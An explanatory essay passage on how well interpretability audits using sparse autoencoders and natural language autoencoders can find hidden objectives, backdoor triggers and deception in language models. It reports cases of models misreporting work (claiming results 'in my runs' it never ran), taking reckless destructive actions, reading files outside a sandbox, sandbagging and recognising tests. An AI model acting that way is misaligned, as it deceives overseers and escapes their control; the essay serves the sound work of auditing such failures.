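Four teams then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

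This result was encouraging for audits with full access, but it is weak evidence about what SAEs contributed. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the biases outright. A problem that arose by accident might have no such documents. Only three teams had full access, and if each had a 37% chance of succeeding, all three would still succeed 5% of the time. Every team also examined the same model, so the game tested detection of only one planted problem.

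Dictionaries have also helped explain problems that researchers already knew about. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI studied models that became broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. The team compared SAE latents before and after this training and found one that responded to morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it made a malicious one behave better. An investigation like this needs the dictionary to contain a relevant latent, but not every feature in the model.

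*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that doesn't use a list of features. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents did better with the tool than without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

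A natural language autoencoder has no dictionary width to choose, but an auditor still has to ask which activations were decoded and what the descriptions left out. Training rewards a description when the activation can be reconstructed from it and doesn't directly reward accuracy, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

### What Anthropic examined in its 2026 models

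Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each major model, and it published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the company trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then estimated which latents most affected particular outputs. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

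In June, Anthropic used interpretability to support a more specific claim about Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. This claim is about what is present in the model, so it can be true no matter how many features the analyses missed.

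Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a larger search with natural language autoencoders. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside the decoded activations and looked for differences between them. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The decoded activations at those tokens described an invented experiment.

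The investigator worked mostly on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Choosing transcripts this way finds problems efficiently, but it can't show how common a problem is or that the released model lacks it. Anthropic presents the results as a selection of interesting behaviours, not as an inventory.

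The company also writes that "full coverage is impossible" in its main behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions. The blind spots it lists include very long tasks, groups of agents and languages other than English.

In November, Anthropic used a similar method to score transcripts of Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the decoded activations link this recognition to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the recognition changes the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how well good conduct in the audit predicts good conduct elsewhere.

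### Google DeepMind's negative results

Whether dictionaries add anything to simpler methods is a separate question. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task that a safety team might have, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers built on SAE latents with a linear probe on the whole activation vector. They were mainly interested in prompts unlike the training examples, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

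The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used only the single best latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fit them well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which gave it access to every latent. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than the one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

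*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after comparing classifiers on more than 100 datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs could also be used to spot flawed datasets and spurious correlations, but simple baselines could do the same.

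The paper notes that other researchers had published few negative results, and that each published success was a detailed study of one example. This gives an auditor reason to expect a lower success rate than the published cases suggest.

One reply is that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, not whether the dictionary is good. Such a classifier may not generalise better even if the concepts are the right ones. This reply is fair for the 20-latent classifiers, but not for the probe trained on reconstructions, which could use any number of latents.

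Another reply comes from Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg, Nikhil Garg and two colleagues, who argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the negative results all involve concepts for which researchers already had labels. With labelled examples of harmful prompts, a probe is the obvious tool. If nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels to train a probe on. This was the case in the auditing game, where the auditors didn't know the hidden objective in advance.

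This suggests using probes for dangers auditors can name and SAEs to look for others. It also makes coverage matter more, because the search for unnamed dangers depends on the SAE's dictionary. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same experiments, says that some future kind of SAE might be more useful, but that hoping for this is different from believing current ones are.

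### A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens

Suppose a model behaves dangerously only after a trigger, perhaps an unusual phrase, that occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. An auditor runs the model on n tokens and watches the latents. If occurrences are independent and the trigger's frequency is p, the chance that it never comes up is about

e^(−pn)

For 100 million tokens, pn is 0.1 and the chance of missing the trigger is 90%.

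| Tokens examined | Chance that the trigger appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |
| 5 billion | 99.3% |

As the 95% row shows, an auditor needs about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with frequency p at least once, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Conversely, an auditor who examines n cases and never finds the event can say with 95% confidence that its frequency is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

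Three billion tokens is practical, well below the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used to train SAEs on a tiny model. But the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the trigger's effect whenever it occurs. The required sample doubles to six billion if the dictionary has a suitable latent only half the time or the auditor overlooks half the cases, and no sample is large enough if the dictionary has no suitable latent.

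False alarms also add to the work of an audit. A detector that wrongly fires on one token in a million will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three billion tokens, and somebody has to examine them all to find the three or so real cases.

Tokens aren't independent, either. If the phrase usually appears ten times in the same document, it appears in a tenth as many documents as it would if it appeared once in each, and the auditor needs about 30 billion tokens. And a person who plants a trigger can choose a random string that never occurs in ordinary text, so sampling such text won't find it.

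Rare triggers can still matter a great deal. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day.

### Choosing the text

The calculation above is about the text an auditor examines, but the text used to train the dictionary also matters because it determines which features get a latent. If the pattern Templeton and colleagues found holds, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of containing a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

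Researchers can improve their chances of finding the feature by collecting text in which it is more common. Suppose they expect danger in conversations about synthesising pathogens, and collect a set of these in which the feature occurs once in a million tokens. They would then need a thousandth as many latents and tokens as before. A dictionary with about a million live latents would have an even chance of containing the feature, and three million tokens of the collected text would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

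Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap between the SAE classifiers and the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Better-chosen training text therefore helps, but it isn't a full remedy.

This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A collection of conversations about pathogens won't help an auditor find a trigger that occurs in tax returns. If the auditor concludes from the collection that a feature is absent, that conclusion also applies only to the collection. To extend it to ordinary text, the auditor has to know how much more common such conversations are in the collection than in ordinary text, and assume that the feature doesn't occur in other kinds of text.

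An audit's coverage also depends on which version of the model researchers use to train the dictionary. If they train it on activations from an early version, the dictionary may have no latent for something the model learns in the last weeks of training.

### Claims that an audit can support

An auditor who doesn't know how many features a model has can't say what percentage of them a dictionary contains, but can still make several weaker claims that don't depend on the total.

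| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | A latent or direction that tracks X, and a change in behaviour when researchers alter it | X may also exist elsewhere in the model |
| X is active on less than a stated share of a stated kind of text | A random sample of that text and a detector with a known miss rate | Other text, other layers, later versions |
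| The audit finds a stated share of planted problems | Repeated blind tests on many planted problems | Real problems may be harder to find |

Presence is the easiest to establish, and most published uses of SAEs in safety work make claims of this type.

One of Anthropic's checks shows how random sampling can provide evidence that a behavior is absent, though the check didn't use interpretability. The company looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A grader model read 500 random transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.6% of the biological and chemical transcripts and fewer than 1% of the cybersecurity transcripts would get a higher rating. If the grader notices only half of all sandbagging,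 the upper limits on the actual rates are twice as high.

By the same arithmetic, the behavioural audit can reveal little about very rare conduct. If a model does something in one out of 10,000 sessions, the chance of it happening even once in 4,100 sessions is only about one in three. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

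A detection rate measures how well the whole audit works, including the dictionary, its labels and the people who read them. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of planted problems, auditors would have to find 29 out of 29. Each trial should use a different problem in a different model, since 29 teams examining the same model would mostly be measuring how hard that one problem is to find.

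### How other auditors state their limits

Veterinary surveys come closest to the absence claim. Vets who declare a region free of a disease can't test every animal, so they state the lowest prevalence their survey was designed to detect, the confidence level and the sensitivity of the test. To detect a disease that affects at least 1% of a large population, with a test that catches 80% of cases, they need to test about 375 animals (3/(0.01 × 0.8)). If all tests are negative, they conclude that any infection probably affects fewer than 1% of animals.

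Financial auditors work to a standard called reasonable assurance, which is high but explicitly not absolute. They decide in advance how large an error would matter and plan their samples accordingly. For example, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of invoices lack approval can get it by checking 59 invoices at random, provided all 59 were approved.

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known bugs to a program before testing it, a software counterpart to planted problems. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and also 40 real ones, the program probably had about 50 real bugs, of which about 10 remain. The estimate is too low if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones, just as capture-recapture estimates are too low when frequencies are unequal.

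Some AI evaluators already describe their scope this carefully. METR (2026), an independent organisation, examined whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. In its summary, METR gives the date of its observations, identifies the snapshot it tested, and states that it had API access and some information from Anthropic. It also discloses that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the text.

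An interpretability audit could be just as specific. Suppose auditors examine three billion random tokens from last month's conversations, at one layer of the released model, and find no activity related to concealing information from users. Suppose the same procedure catches 80% of planted cases. If real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that such activity occurs at that layer on fewer than one in 800 million tokens of similar conversations. Readers can tell from this claim what the audit didn't cover. "We examined 12 million features and found no deception" is less informative, though it sounds stronger, because it gives neither a frequency nor a miss rate.

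### Whether partial coverage is enough

A serious problem may leave more than one trace, and an auditor needs to find only one. If a hidden objective affects five features and a dictionary has an independent 60% chance of containing each, it has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The hidden objective in the auditing game left more than one trace, because it affected the model's answers on many unrelated topics.

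Other evidence reduces the risk further. Suppose auditors put the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and their audit would find one 75% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance drops to about 2.7%. If a different audit with the same success rate also finds nothing, it drops to about 0.7%. On this view, interpretability can leave gaps as long as it catches some of what behavioural tests, monitoring and reviews of the training data miss.

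Both calculations assume that misses are independent, which is doubtful. Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, so if an objective concerns a rare subject, all five of its features may be missing. Two audits can also miss the same features, and if the second misses exactly what the first one missed, the chance stays at 2.7%.

Anthropic's audits have several possible sources of shared error. In the September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 helped run the behavioural audit, judged its results, and reviewed a draft of the chapter that reported them. A Claude-based investigator also read activations decoded by a tool whose two parts start as copies of the model under study. Olah warned in 2023 that relying on AI to audit AI could make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

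Outside evaluators can help with this. Anthropic reports that a partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The company's own evaluations had missed this. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit, so earlier checks had missed it too. This is evidence that varied audits find more problems, and that a large set of internal tests can all miss the same problem for at least one whole generation of models.

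Deliberately hidden faults are the hardest case for partial coverage. Sampling theory assumes that whatever is being sampled doesn't respond to the audit. According to financial auditing standards, auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error because people who commit fraud try to hide it. An attacker who plants a trigger can pick one that normal text never contains, and a model that detects a test can behave well until the test is over. A partial dictionary with a measured miss rate can add real assurance about accidental faults that occur reasonably often. It adds little assurance about deliberately hidden faults if the miss rate was measured on random text or easy planted problems. Auditors would have to measure it on problems that someone has tried hard to hide.
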